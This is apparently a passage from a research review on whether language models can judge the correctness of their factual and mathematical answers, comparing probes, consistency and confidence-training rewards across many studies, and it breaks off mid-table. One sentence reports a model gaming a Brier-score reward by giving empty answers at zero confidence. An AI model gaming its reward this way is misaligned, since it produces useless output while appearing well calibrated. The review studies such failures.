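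Kadavath and colleagues and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that probes can predict, before a model writes anything, whether it will succeed on factual questions and, less accurately, on mathematics. The claim that there is no hidden confidence therefore goes too far. A more cautious reading is that this model expressed little of that information when it had to answer at once.

### What checking costs

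If a model must solve a problem before judging whether it can, the judgement comes too late to help decide whether to attempt the problem. When the choice is between answering alone and passing the question to a stronger model, the first model has already used the computation needed for an attempt. The judgement can still help decide whether to show the answer, try again or look something up.

Kale estimates that judging an answer afterwards takes 2.2–2.5 times as much compute as a forecast. The compute needed also depends on the question. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, stated confidence came close to semantic entropy after about 200 tokens of reasoning on factual questions, but only after about 3,500 on mathematics. They point out that people ask for stated confidence because it takes little compute, yet it was barely informative when the model used few tokens.

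Kale tried to get some of the benefit of judging after the answer without having to generate the answer first. He trained a probe on activations from after the answer, then trained a second predictor to estimate that probe's score from activations before the answer. The second predictor had an AUROC of 0.73 on facts and 0.65 on mathematics, about halfway between ordinary probes that used activations from before the answer and those that used activations from after it. It also improved calibration on new datasets of the same kind. It did not consistently beat an ordinary probe when Kale trained and tested it on different kinds of questions, such as facts and mathematics.

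### When reasoning makes a wrong answer more convincing

Suppose a shirt costs $80 after a 20% discount, and a model works out the original price as 80 × 1.2 = $96. The original price was $100, but the multiplication is right, so repeating it would only make the model more confident. The model will catch the error only if it questions the method or checks whether taking 20% off $96 gives $80.

*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that models became more confident in their chosen option when they reasoned first, especially when the option was wrong. This may be partly because a derivation that ends in "so the answer must be B" makes B a very likely next token, whether or not the derivation is sound.

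This need not conflict with the gains that reasoning models showed, because those models often consider other answers before choosing one. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* found that non-reasoning models did not become steadily better calibrated as they wrote more, and on one factual dataset their confidence was most accurate before they wrote any reasoning. Even reasoning models remain overconfident. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, average confidence in wrong answers fell only to about 80%.

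*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also found that longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more overconfident. However, the model was guessing how confident scientists were in statements about climate and health, so the test is weak evidence of how well it judges its own answers.

A sentence expressing confidence or doubt can also change what a model does next, whether or not it is justified. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) added either "I feel confident in my answer." or "I do not feel confident in my answer." to the end of a model's reasoning. The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called a tool for help. Across nine open models and two sets of multi-step questions, the sentence of doubt raised the rate of tool calls by a median of 20.6 percentage points. Only 42% of the changed decisions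 were appropriate, meaning that the model sought help with a question it failed alone or answered without help when it could solve the question. That was about 2 points better than changing decisions at random.

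## Does training a model to judge its factual answers improve its judgement of its reasoning?

Researchers can train a model to judge more accurately whether its answers are right. Trivia is convenient for this because the answers are easy to check. The most direct test so far gives little evidence that training on trivia helps a model judge its answers to word problems, though the test has serious weaknesses. Researchers had more success when they trained a model on questions that require combining facts from a text and let it reason before judging its answers.

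### How to train confidence

Researchers training a model to state its confidence need a target for each question, but nobody knows the true probability that the model will get a question right. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, used GPT-3's accuracy on all questions of the same type as the target, so easy and hard questions of the same type had the same target. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained models to predict whether their own answers were right, much as Kadavath and colleagues had done with P(IK).

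Steyvers and colleagues gave each question its own target. They worked with GPT-4.1-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times and find its most common answer. The share of the ten answers that match it is the question's consistency. (For trivia, another model first groups answers that mean the same thing.)
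2. Take all questions with the same consistency and work out how often the most common answer was right. If that was 35% for questions with a consistency of 0.8, the target confidence for each of them is 0.35.
3. Add a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction, so that the model doesn't just memorise a few values.
4. Fine-tune the model to reply with its most common answer and the target confidence.

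The correct answers affect the targets only through the averages in the second step. When the team skipped that step and trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw consistency, the model's AUROC hardly changed, but its ECE was 0.27 higher. So the model learned to rank its answers from consistency alone, and the correct answers only improved its calibration.

### Gains on familiar and new subjects

The team trained separate versions of each model on TriviaQA, on GSM8K's word problems and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They trained another version on all three. They removed many of the questions on which all ten answers agreed, which made the sets harder than the originals.

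On word problems, the models had to reply with a whole number and a confidence, apparently without writing out any steps. Even on the full GSM8K set, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right only 46% of the time. These results therefore concern inference without chain of thought.

Training on a subject usually made the model's confidence better at distinguishing right from wrong answers to new questions from that subject. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 on word problems, from 0.75 to 0.83 on trivia and from 0.52 to 0.68 on MMLU-Pro. The version trained on all three sets did about as well on each as the version trained on that set alone, so learning to judge one kind of question did not interfere with learning to judge another.

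The team then took the version of each model trained on all three sets and tested it on subjects it had not seen. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions, from 0.58 to 0.63 on legal questions and from 0.67 to 0.73 on common misconceptions. Llama's rose from 0.54 to 0.71 on the medical questions, but by only 0.04 on the legal questions and 0.01 on the misconceptions. For both models, ECE fell on the medical and legal questions and rose on the misconceptions.

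This is the paper's main evidence that the training carries over, but it can't show that learning to judge facts helps a model judge its reasoning, because the training set included 2,000 word problems and mathematics and physics questions from MMLU-Pro.

### From trivia to word problems

The supplementary tables include results for model versions trained only on trivia and tested on word problems, and the reverse. Each cell below gives the score before and after training.

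| Model | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Trivia | Word problems | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.75 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Word problems | Word problems | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.21 → 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Trivia | Word problems | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Word problems | Word problems | 0.62 → 0.83 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.29 → 0.28 |
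| GPT-4.1-mini | Word problems | Trivia | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.41 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Trivia | Trivia | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.49 → 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Word problems | Trivia | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.19 | 0.64 → 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Trivia | Trivia | 0.73 → 0.74 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.64 → 0.64 |

Trivia training raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on word problems by 0.10, compared with 0.23 from training on word problems, but the gain from trivia may not reflect better self-knowledge. The model's accuracy on word problems fell from 21% to 6% after trivia training, and the problems it still got right were probably the easiest ones, which are easier to tell apart from the rest. With only about 60 right answers among 1,000 problems, the AUROC also has a standard error of about 0.04. The paper does not explain the drop in accuracy, but ten passes over just 800 trivia questions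 may have damaged the model's ability to calculate without writing anything down.

Llama kept most of its accuracy, and its AUROC on word problems did not improve. However, trivia training had raised its AUROC on trivia by only 0.01, so there was hardly any gain to transfer.

Calibration improved in all these cases, but this seems to be largely because stated confidence fell. An accuracy of 0.30 and an ECE of 0.66 imply that Llama's average confidence on word problems was about 0.96 before training. After trivia training it was about 0.78. The model became less overconfident about word problems, but its confidence scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

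The test of transfer in the opposite direction, from word problems to trivia, gave a clearer result. Training on word problems raised both models' AUROC on word problems by more than 0.2 but did not noticeably improve it on trivia. However, even training directly on trivia raised AUROC on trivia by only 0.08 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.01 for Llama, so there was little room for word-problem training to improve it.

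Of the three sets, only training on MMLU-Pro raised both models' AUROC on both of the others. On word problems, GPT-4.1-mini rose to 0.61 and Llama to 0.65, and each gained 0.03 on trivia. This may be because MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, or just because some of its questions require calculation.

### Choosing between two questions

The team also trained the models to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. One score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question with the higher consistency. The other is the share in which it chose the question it got right, counting only pairs where it got exactly one right. Guessing would score 0.5 on both, as it does on AUROC.

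Llama's results on this task are the clearest evidence against transfer. After training on pairs of trivia questions, its agreement with consistency rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on new trivia pairs but fell from 0.61 to 0.54 on pairs of word problems. Its success at choosing the word problem it had answered correctly also fell, from 0.58 to 0.54. Training directly on pairs of word problems raised the two word-problem scores to 0.71 and 0.74, so both had plenty of room to improve.

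GPT-4.1-mini's results are mixed. Trivia training raised its agreement with consistency on word problems from 0.61 to 0.63, but lowered its success at choosing the right one from 0.75 to 0.73. Direct training did not improve the second score either.

The 0.75 before training is surprising, because the same model's stated percentages on word problems had an AUROC of only 0.53. The two figures are not fully comparable, since the team only used pairs that differed in consistency, which makes the choice easier. Still, the model seems to have had information about its chances of being right that its percentages, nearly all high, did not reflect. Training on percentages may therefore have partly taught it to report information it already had.

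Training a model to report confidence in one form, either as percentages or by choosing between paired questions, did not improve its reports in the other. After training on percentages from all three sets, GPT-4.1-mini's agreement with consistency on pairs from the three new subjects fell by 0.02. After training on pairs, the AUROC of its percentages fell by 0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero. Training on both forms together raised the AUROC of its percentages on new subjects by 0.03 compared with training on percentages alone. Joint training did the same for Llama but made it worse at choosing between questions.

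Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learn the two forms separately. Training can therefore fail to carry over to a new way of asking about the same subjects, so the failure of trivia training to carry over to word problems may be due more to the narrowness of fine-tuning than to any difference between recall and inference.

### Training on questions that combine facts

Two other studies trained models on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining two facts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, did without sampled answers and targets. The model answers once and then gives a percentage. Training penalises the squared gap between that percentage and the result *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the model assigns a probability *qᵢ* to each percentage *i* it could write, the penalty is an average over all of them:

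$$\ell=\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The average squared error is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of success. If the model is right seven times out of ten, always answering 70% gives an average squared error of 0.21, while always answering 100% gives 0.30.

The table gives ECE before and after this training, for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

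| Model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.37 → 0.17 | 0.29 → 0.21 |

For every model, calibration improved more on trivia than on word problems. This may be because HotpotQA questions resemble trivia in subject and format. Another possible explanation is a general fall in confidence, which would help most where a model had been most overconfident. Two of the three models started out better calibrated on word problems than on trivia. However, Li and colleagues also report gains in AUROC, which a uniform fall in confidence could not produce.

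Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, got much better results on mathematics by letting the model reason first. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward. Their model, Qwen 2.5 7B, writes out its reasoning and an answer, then discusses what could be wrong with it, and finally states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

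$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at the same confidence but only −0.04 at a confidence of 0.2. The model therefore scores best on average by choosing the answer most likely to be right and honestly stating how likely it is.

The team trained it on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, a third with one and a third with neither. The table compares the AUROC of the model's stated confidence before and after training. The last column shows a version rewarded only for right answers, whose confidence is measured as the average probability of the tokens in its final answer.

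| Test | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The model's judgement of its mathematics answers improved a lot, and not just because the answers themselves improved. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 86.3% on GSM8K but stayed about the same on MATH-500. Ordinary training on HotpotQA doesn't explain the gains either. When a model was rewarded only for right answers, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on every test, which is no better than chance. The team also used the same method to train a model on mathematics problems. It reached 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.67 on MATH-500, or 0.73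 and 0.81 if it was first given examples of written doubts. Training on HotpotQA therefore helped with judging mathematics about as much as most direct training did, though the models differed in accuracy.

This is the best evidence that training a model to judge its answers to factual questions can also improve its judgement of its reasoning. However, the training required the model to combine statements from a text and notice when one was missing, rather than recall facts. That is closer to checking an argument than to sensing whether a fact is in memory, and the same kind of checking also works on mathematics.

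The training also works on recalled facts. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, the trained model gave a made-up name, added a comment that this person was not well known in the field, and gave a confidence of 0.25. The version rewarded only for correct answers gave a different wrong name with a confidence of 100.

Most of the benefit remains when the model doesn't write about its doubts. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip that discussion, its average ECE on the new datasets rose only from 0.21 to 0.26. When they asked the version rewarded only for right answers to discuss its doubts, its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39. The models still reasoned before answering in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without written reasoning.

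### What a trained model learns to detect

A model that learns to judge its answers may be learning how accurate it is on certain subjects, or it may be learning to detect how strongly it favours one answer. The two can lead to different judgements on new questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions, to find out which of the two models learn.

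They used MMLU-Pro, a set of medical exam questions and a set of calculations, such as 48,213 × 87. They measured a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the right option. Its output consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are on one option, right or wrong:

$$\text{Con}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{j=1}^{M}p_j\log p_j$$

where *M* is the number of options and *pⱼ* the probability of option *j*. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always gives the same answer.

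Suppose a model has four options for 48,213 × 87 and gives a probability of 0.97 to 4,194,831 and 0.01 to each of the others. Its output consistency is 0.88. But the right answer is 4,194,531, so its accuracy on this question is 0.01. If it had given 0.97 to the right answer instead, its accuracy would be 0.97 and its consistency would still be 0.88.

The team added a small set of trainable weights to each model and a probe on its last layer. They trained both to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options, before any answer was generated. The test questions came from categories left out of training, such as philosophy or ophthalmology.

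After training, the correlation between the accuracy a probe predicted and the actual accuracy was 0.73 on average. Before training, when the models stated a percentage in words, it was 0.04. This difference exaggerates the effect of training because the method of prediction also changed, and probes often find information that a model doesn't state.

On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, the trained predictions followed output consistency more closely than accuracy. For one model, Qwen3.5 9B, predictions on new medical questions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its predictions were high both for questions it nearly always got right and for many it nearly always got wrong. They never fell below 25%, the chance level for four options, although the model's accuracy was often close to zero.

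On calculations, the same model's predictions correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency, probably because the test questions closely resembled the training questions. The test category was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training had included multiplication by two- and three-digit numbers.

To test this explanation, Yax and colleagues evaluated each trained model on all the datasets. Predictions from models trained on calculations tracked accuracy on calculations but consistency on every other dataset. Predictions from models trained on MMLU-Pro or medical questions tracked consistency on all datasets. Predictions for individual questions also shifted from accuracy towards consistency as the questions became less similar to those in the training set.

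The models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. Yax and colleagues compare tracking consistency to first-person knowledge, because the model draws on its own state, and tracking accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model answer many similar questions. The comparison is useful, but an outside observer can also learn which questions make most models hesitate, so another model might predict consistency just as well. The study did not test this.

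The study left out multi-step reasoning to separate knowing an answer from mistakes in reasoning or planning. The models could not write anything before choosing an option. The calculations require inference, but only of a narrow kind. In the closest test of transfer from recall to inference, models trained on medical questions judged calculations. Their predictions followed consistency, which suggests that they could apply something learned from facts to calculations.

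### Does consistency carry over to reasoning?

How useful that would be depends on how well consistency itself predicts success at reasoning. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by sampling ten answers to each question in the full datasets.

| Model | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, word problems | ECE, trivia | ECE, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
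| Qwen3 VL 30B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Ranking answers by their consistency worked about as well for word problems as for trivia. A model that learned to report its consistency on any question could therefore judge both kinds of answer well, even if it had trained only on trivia.

The trivia-trained versions of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama evidently did not learn this. On word problems, their stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.60, while consistency had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.86 on the same questions. Stated confidence reached 0.76 and 0.83 in the versions trained on word problems, so both models could learn to express nearly all of this information in a single reply.

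This seems to contradict what Yax and colleagues found, which is that consistency tracking carries over, but the experiments differ. Their models trained on about 10,000 to 109,000 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini trained on 800 trivia questions. Their multiple-choice format also makes consistency easy to find, because the answer is the next token and the model's probabilities for it already measure consistency. In a word problem with an open answer, the probabilities are spread over numbers that may take several tokens to write.

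Their evidence for transfer is also partly relative. They report that predictions on other datasets correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy, by about 0.13. This difference shows which signal the predictions followed more closely, but not how closely they followed it, since correlations of 0.90 and 0.77 would give the same difference as 0.40 and 0.27.

Chain of thought could make it harder for a model to tell in advance whether its attempts at a problem will reach the same answer. Before the model has written anything, its next-token probabilities concern how the solution will begin, and its attempts may begin the same way whether or not their answers will agree. To judge its consistency, the model would have to predict where a range of unwritten solutions would end. None of these experiments shows that a model trained to judge its factual answers can do this.

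Once the model has written a solution, its probabilities mostly reflect the answer it has just reached. Damani and colleagues found that answer probability was far too high on most tests, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.55 on MATH-500. It still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones well in mathematics, but did no better than chance on trivia. Answer probability after reasoning is therefore a different signal from how often the model reaches the same answer in separate attempts, and it may not work equally well for recall and inference.

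### When consistency misleads

A model can make the same reasoning error every time. If a car travels 60 km at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h, its average speed is 48 km/h, because the 120 km take two and a half hours. A model that always averages the two speeds will answer 50 in all ten attempts, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is 0. Koriat's theory predicts the same kind of confident mistake in people.

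Such errors seem more common on word problems than on trivia, at least when models can't write out steps. This would explain why the ECE of consistency in the table above was 0.21–0.27 on word problems and only 0.04–0.11 on trivia. A model that learned from trivia how to convert consistency into confidence would therefore be overconfident on word problems.

This can also harm discrimination on a mix of the two kinds of question. Suppose a model answers half the questions of each kind consistently. On trivia, 95% of its consistent answers and 50% of its inconsistent ones are right. On word problems, 45% and 5% are right. Consistency then has an AUROC of 0.78 for trivia and 0.77 for word problems, but only 0.71 for both together. The AUROC falls because consistency ranks a consistent answer to a word problem above an inconsistent answer to a trivia question, although the trivia answer is slightly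 more likely to be right. A system that used this confidence to decide which answers to send to a stronger model would send too few word problems.

Training can even reward consistency whether or not the model is right. In *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), a model invents tasks, judges eight times whether it could do each one, and earns a reward equal to the share of judgements that agree with the majority. A model that wrongly called a task feasible all eight times would earn the full reward. On a test of telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, the F1 score (which combines how many such questions a model finds with how often it is right about them) rose from 56% to 63% for one model and from 62% to 68% for another. So rewarding agreement can help, but this test doesn't measure whether the models can tell which answerable questions they will get right.

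A model can learn to spot some of its consistent errors if its training includes others like them. Yax and colleagues suspect that a model may be unable to detect consistent errors, because it can be as confident in a false belief as in a true one, but this is too strong as a general rule. Cheang and colleagues' probe did better than guessing even at separating right answers from errors that came from strong associations. In the calculation experiment, the predictions were low even for wrong options that the model strongly favoured. Training on many similar calculations may have taught the predictor to recognise patterns in the errors, or even to calculate better than the original model. Training on trivia can't provide examples of reasoning errors like averaging two speeds.

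## Does training on reasoning improve a model's judgement of its factual knowledge?

If a model used the same signal to judge what it knows and what it can infer, learning to judge its mathematics better should also make it better at judging its factual answers. This matters because developers do much of their reasoning training on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers, but people also ask the models about many other subjects.

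Steyvers and colleagues found no noticeable gain on trivia after training models to state their confidence on word problems, but those models could not reason first and had little room to improve on trivia. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, where models can reason first, sometimes helps them tell their right factual answers from their wrong ones if it rewards accurate confidence, but mostly does not if it rewards only right answers.

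### A reward for accurate confidence

Standard reasoning training rewards right answers and gives nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a reward that discourages guessing. They first tried giving Qwen3 4B, a small open model, a required confidence level *t* with each mathematics problem. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is right more than 75% of the time. The model did not learn this rule, and refused about equally often whatever the value of *t*.

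They then had the model answer every problem and state a confidence *p*. For any threshold *t*, the answer counts if *p* is at least *t*, and otherwise the model has in effect refused. They rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for a refusal, and averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

$$R=\int_0^p (2y-1)\,dt+\int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = y-(p-y)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and (*p* − *y*)² is the Brier score of a single answer. Damani and colleagues had used the same reward, but reached it from a different starting point.

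Wu and colleagues also tried several variants. One gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which punishes confident errors more heavily. In two others, the model states its confidence in each step of the solution, and either the product or the lowest of these values is used as the confidence in the answer. Another variant doesn't need the model to state its confidence. It uses the critic, a second network in their training algorithm that learns to predict the reward, and takes the critic's prediction at the last token as the confidence.

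All the training problems were mathematical. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.90 after training with the reward above. A version rewarded only for right answers reached 0.79, with similar accuracy.

### The test on obscure facts

Wu and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA's questions about obscure facts. The table compares this model with the original model and three larger models from 2025. The table's calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE that is calculated without bins.

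| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to state confidence | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 4B, critic's prediction | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

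Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that a model can carry into areas where it knows little. The fall in calibration error is weak evidence for this, because the model gets so few of these questions right that it could reduce the error just by lowering its confidence on all of them. If it had stated 6% every time, its calibration would have been almost perfect and its Brier score about 0.055, far better than GPT-5's, but its AUROC would have been 0.5, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model stayed very overconfident, though the figures imply that its average confidence fell from about 0.88 to about 0.52.

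The evidence for the claim is the 0.14 rise in AUROC. If the test used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, the trained model answered about 250 correctly, and the standard error is about 0.02. Training on mathematics therefore made the model's stated confidence a better indicator of which facts it got right.

It is less clear what the model learned. The SimpleQA results do not include the stated confidence of the version rewarded only for right answers, so some of the gain may come from practice at reasoning rather than from the reward for confidence. The model may also have learned to use more of the confidence scale. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after some kinds of calibration training, stated confidences cluster on a few values, which right and wrong answers share. If training on mathematics taught the model to spread its confidences out, that could raise AUROC on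 facts too, even if the model uses different signals to judge its mathematics and its factual knowledge.

Differences in how hard the questions are could also explain some of the result. The 6% of questions that a small model gets right are probably about better-known subjects, and another model could identify those questions too.

Wu and colleagues say that the critic transferred less well than stated confidence. That is true of its calibration, but its AUROC was slightly higher. The two methods are hard to compare because the critic judged a differently trained model, which got only about half as many answers right.

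### When only right answers earn a reward

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thinking Out Loud* that reasoning training improved models' judgement of their answers much more in mathematics than on factual questions. They compared chat models with reasoning models of the same size. For two sizes of Qwen 2.5, they tested the chat version, a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and that fine-tuned version after reinforcement learning on code (14B) or mathematics (32B). They also compared DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the AUROC of each model's stated confidence, in that order.

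| Models | AIME (mathematics) | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.67 → 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.62 → 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.75 → 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.70 → 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.62 → 0.61 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.77 → 0.79 |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 → 0.94 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.74 → 0.77 |

The gains were small on FreshQA, and there were hardly any on SimpleQA. FreshQA has factual questions whose answers may change over time, and some that rest on false premises.

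The large gains in AUROC and calibration on AIME coincide with large gains in accuracy, for example from 11% to 58% for the 14B models. This makes the rise in AUROC hard to interpret. The 14B models' ECE on AIME fell from 0.76 to 0.22, mainly because their accuracy rose closer to their average confidence, which fell only from about 0.87 to 0.80 (calculated from these figures).

The Qwen models' accuracy on SimpleQA stayed between 5% and 7%, so the same could not happen there. ECE rose from 0.63 to 0.71 across the 14B models, and started and ended at 0.62 for the 32B models. It fell from 0.52 for DeepSeek's V3 to 0.32 for R1. But R1 also answered more questions correctly (30% against 21%) and differs from V3 in more than its reasoning training, so the drop is hard to attribute to that training.

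### The same problems with two rewards

The results of Wu and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues seem to conflict, but the models that Zeng and colleagues tested were not rewarded for accurate confidence. Two other studies isolate the effect of that reward by training the same model on the same mathematics problems with and without it. Damani and colleagues ran the first, and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reruns their method alongside a new one. The table gives the AUROC of stated confidence on tasks outside mathematics. The models in the last column were all trained with the reward *y* − (*p* − *y*)².

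| Study, model and test | Before training | Right answers only | Right answers and accurate confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, Qwen 2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Damani, Qwen 2.5 7B, SimpleQA | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen 2.5 7B, three factual sets | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3 8B, six unfamiliar sets | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B, six unfamiliar sets | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

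Three of the six unfamiliar sets are factual, and the other three need more reasoning.

Rewarding accurate confidence did better than rewarding only right answers in four of the five rows, and about the same in the fifth. But compared with the model before training, the gain was large only on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, Damani and colleagues' model became less overconfident, with its ECE falling from 0.81 to 0.54, but its AUROC barely changed, so it was not noticeably better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

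Damani and colleagues got better results when they first showed the model 500 solutions to mathematics problems, each with a check of its steps written by DeepSeek-R1. After the same reinforcement learning, AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.60 on SimpleQA, about as good as after training on HotpotQA, whose questions look much more like trivia. However, this version often found the right answer in its reasoning and then gave an unrelated number as its final answer, and errors like these may be easy to spot. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised its average accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 44% to 50% but lowered its AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62, compared with 0.60 for the model trained without the 500 examples.

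Damani and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model to classify mathematics solutions as right or wrong. Its AUROC was 0.77–0.81 on three sets of mathematics problems, but only 0.57 on TriviaQA and 0.45 on SimpleQA. Transfer to trivia seems to depend on the model learning to write its own confidence after reasoning, not just on learning to tell right mathematics from wrong.

In Lee and Lee's new method, the model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. The reward favours agreement between the two when the answer is right, and penalises confidence in the reasoning when it is wrong. On the three factual sets, Qwen 2.5 7B again reached an AUROC of only 0.54. This is a weak test of transfer, because its AUROC on mathematics had risen only from 0.58 to 0.60. Qwen3 8B provides a better test, because its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.83. On the six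 unfamiliar sets, it rose only from 0.65 to 0.69. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, this model's AUROC still rose to 0.66 on mathematics, but fell to 0.55 on the unfamiliar sets.

Lee and Lee also reran a version of Wu and colleagues' method. AUROC on the six sets fell slightly after training, to 0.51 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.60 for Qwen3 8B. This suggests that transfer depends on details of the training. It does not refute the SimpleQA result, because Lee and Lee's version combines confidences from different points in the reasoning, while the one Wu and colleagues tested states a single confidence in the answer.

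One of Lee and Lee's controls shows how little calibration can reveal about self-knowledge. They randomly shuffled their trained model's confidences among its answers. On the unfamiliar sets, ECE was 0.50 for the version rewarded only for right answers, 0.16 for the model trained with their method, and 0.19 after shuffling. About nine tenths of the improvement therefore remained when the confidences had nothing to do with individual answers. Lee and Lee rightly cite the difference between 0.16 and 0.19 as evidence that the gain does not come only from a wider spread of confidences, but that difference is small.

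Calibration can improve while discrimination gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised confidence training lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from 0.66 to 0.61, and that adding reinforcement learning with a reward for confidence gave the best results overall. Damani and colleagues produced an extreme case by rewarding a model only for a low Brier score. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its calibration was perfect, but its accuracy was zero and its AUROC was undefined.

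Rewarding only right answers does little to directly improve how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that a model's confidence varied little across its sampled attempts, so there are few better-calibrated attempts for such a reward to reinforce. Any improvement in calibration then has to come as a side effect of better reasoning, which helps much more with solving a competition problem than with recalling an obscure award winner.

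### Willingness to say "I don't know"

A model can also show doubt by declining to answer. How often it declines depends on how confident it must be before it answers, as well as on how well it can judge its answers. The same two factors affect the yes-or-no answers that Moran and Whiting collected.

Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models declined to answer far less often. The table shows how many SimpleQA and FreshQA questions each model did not attempt.

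| Models | Chat version | Fine-tuned on reasoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
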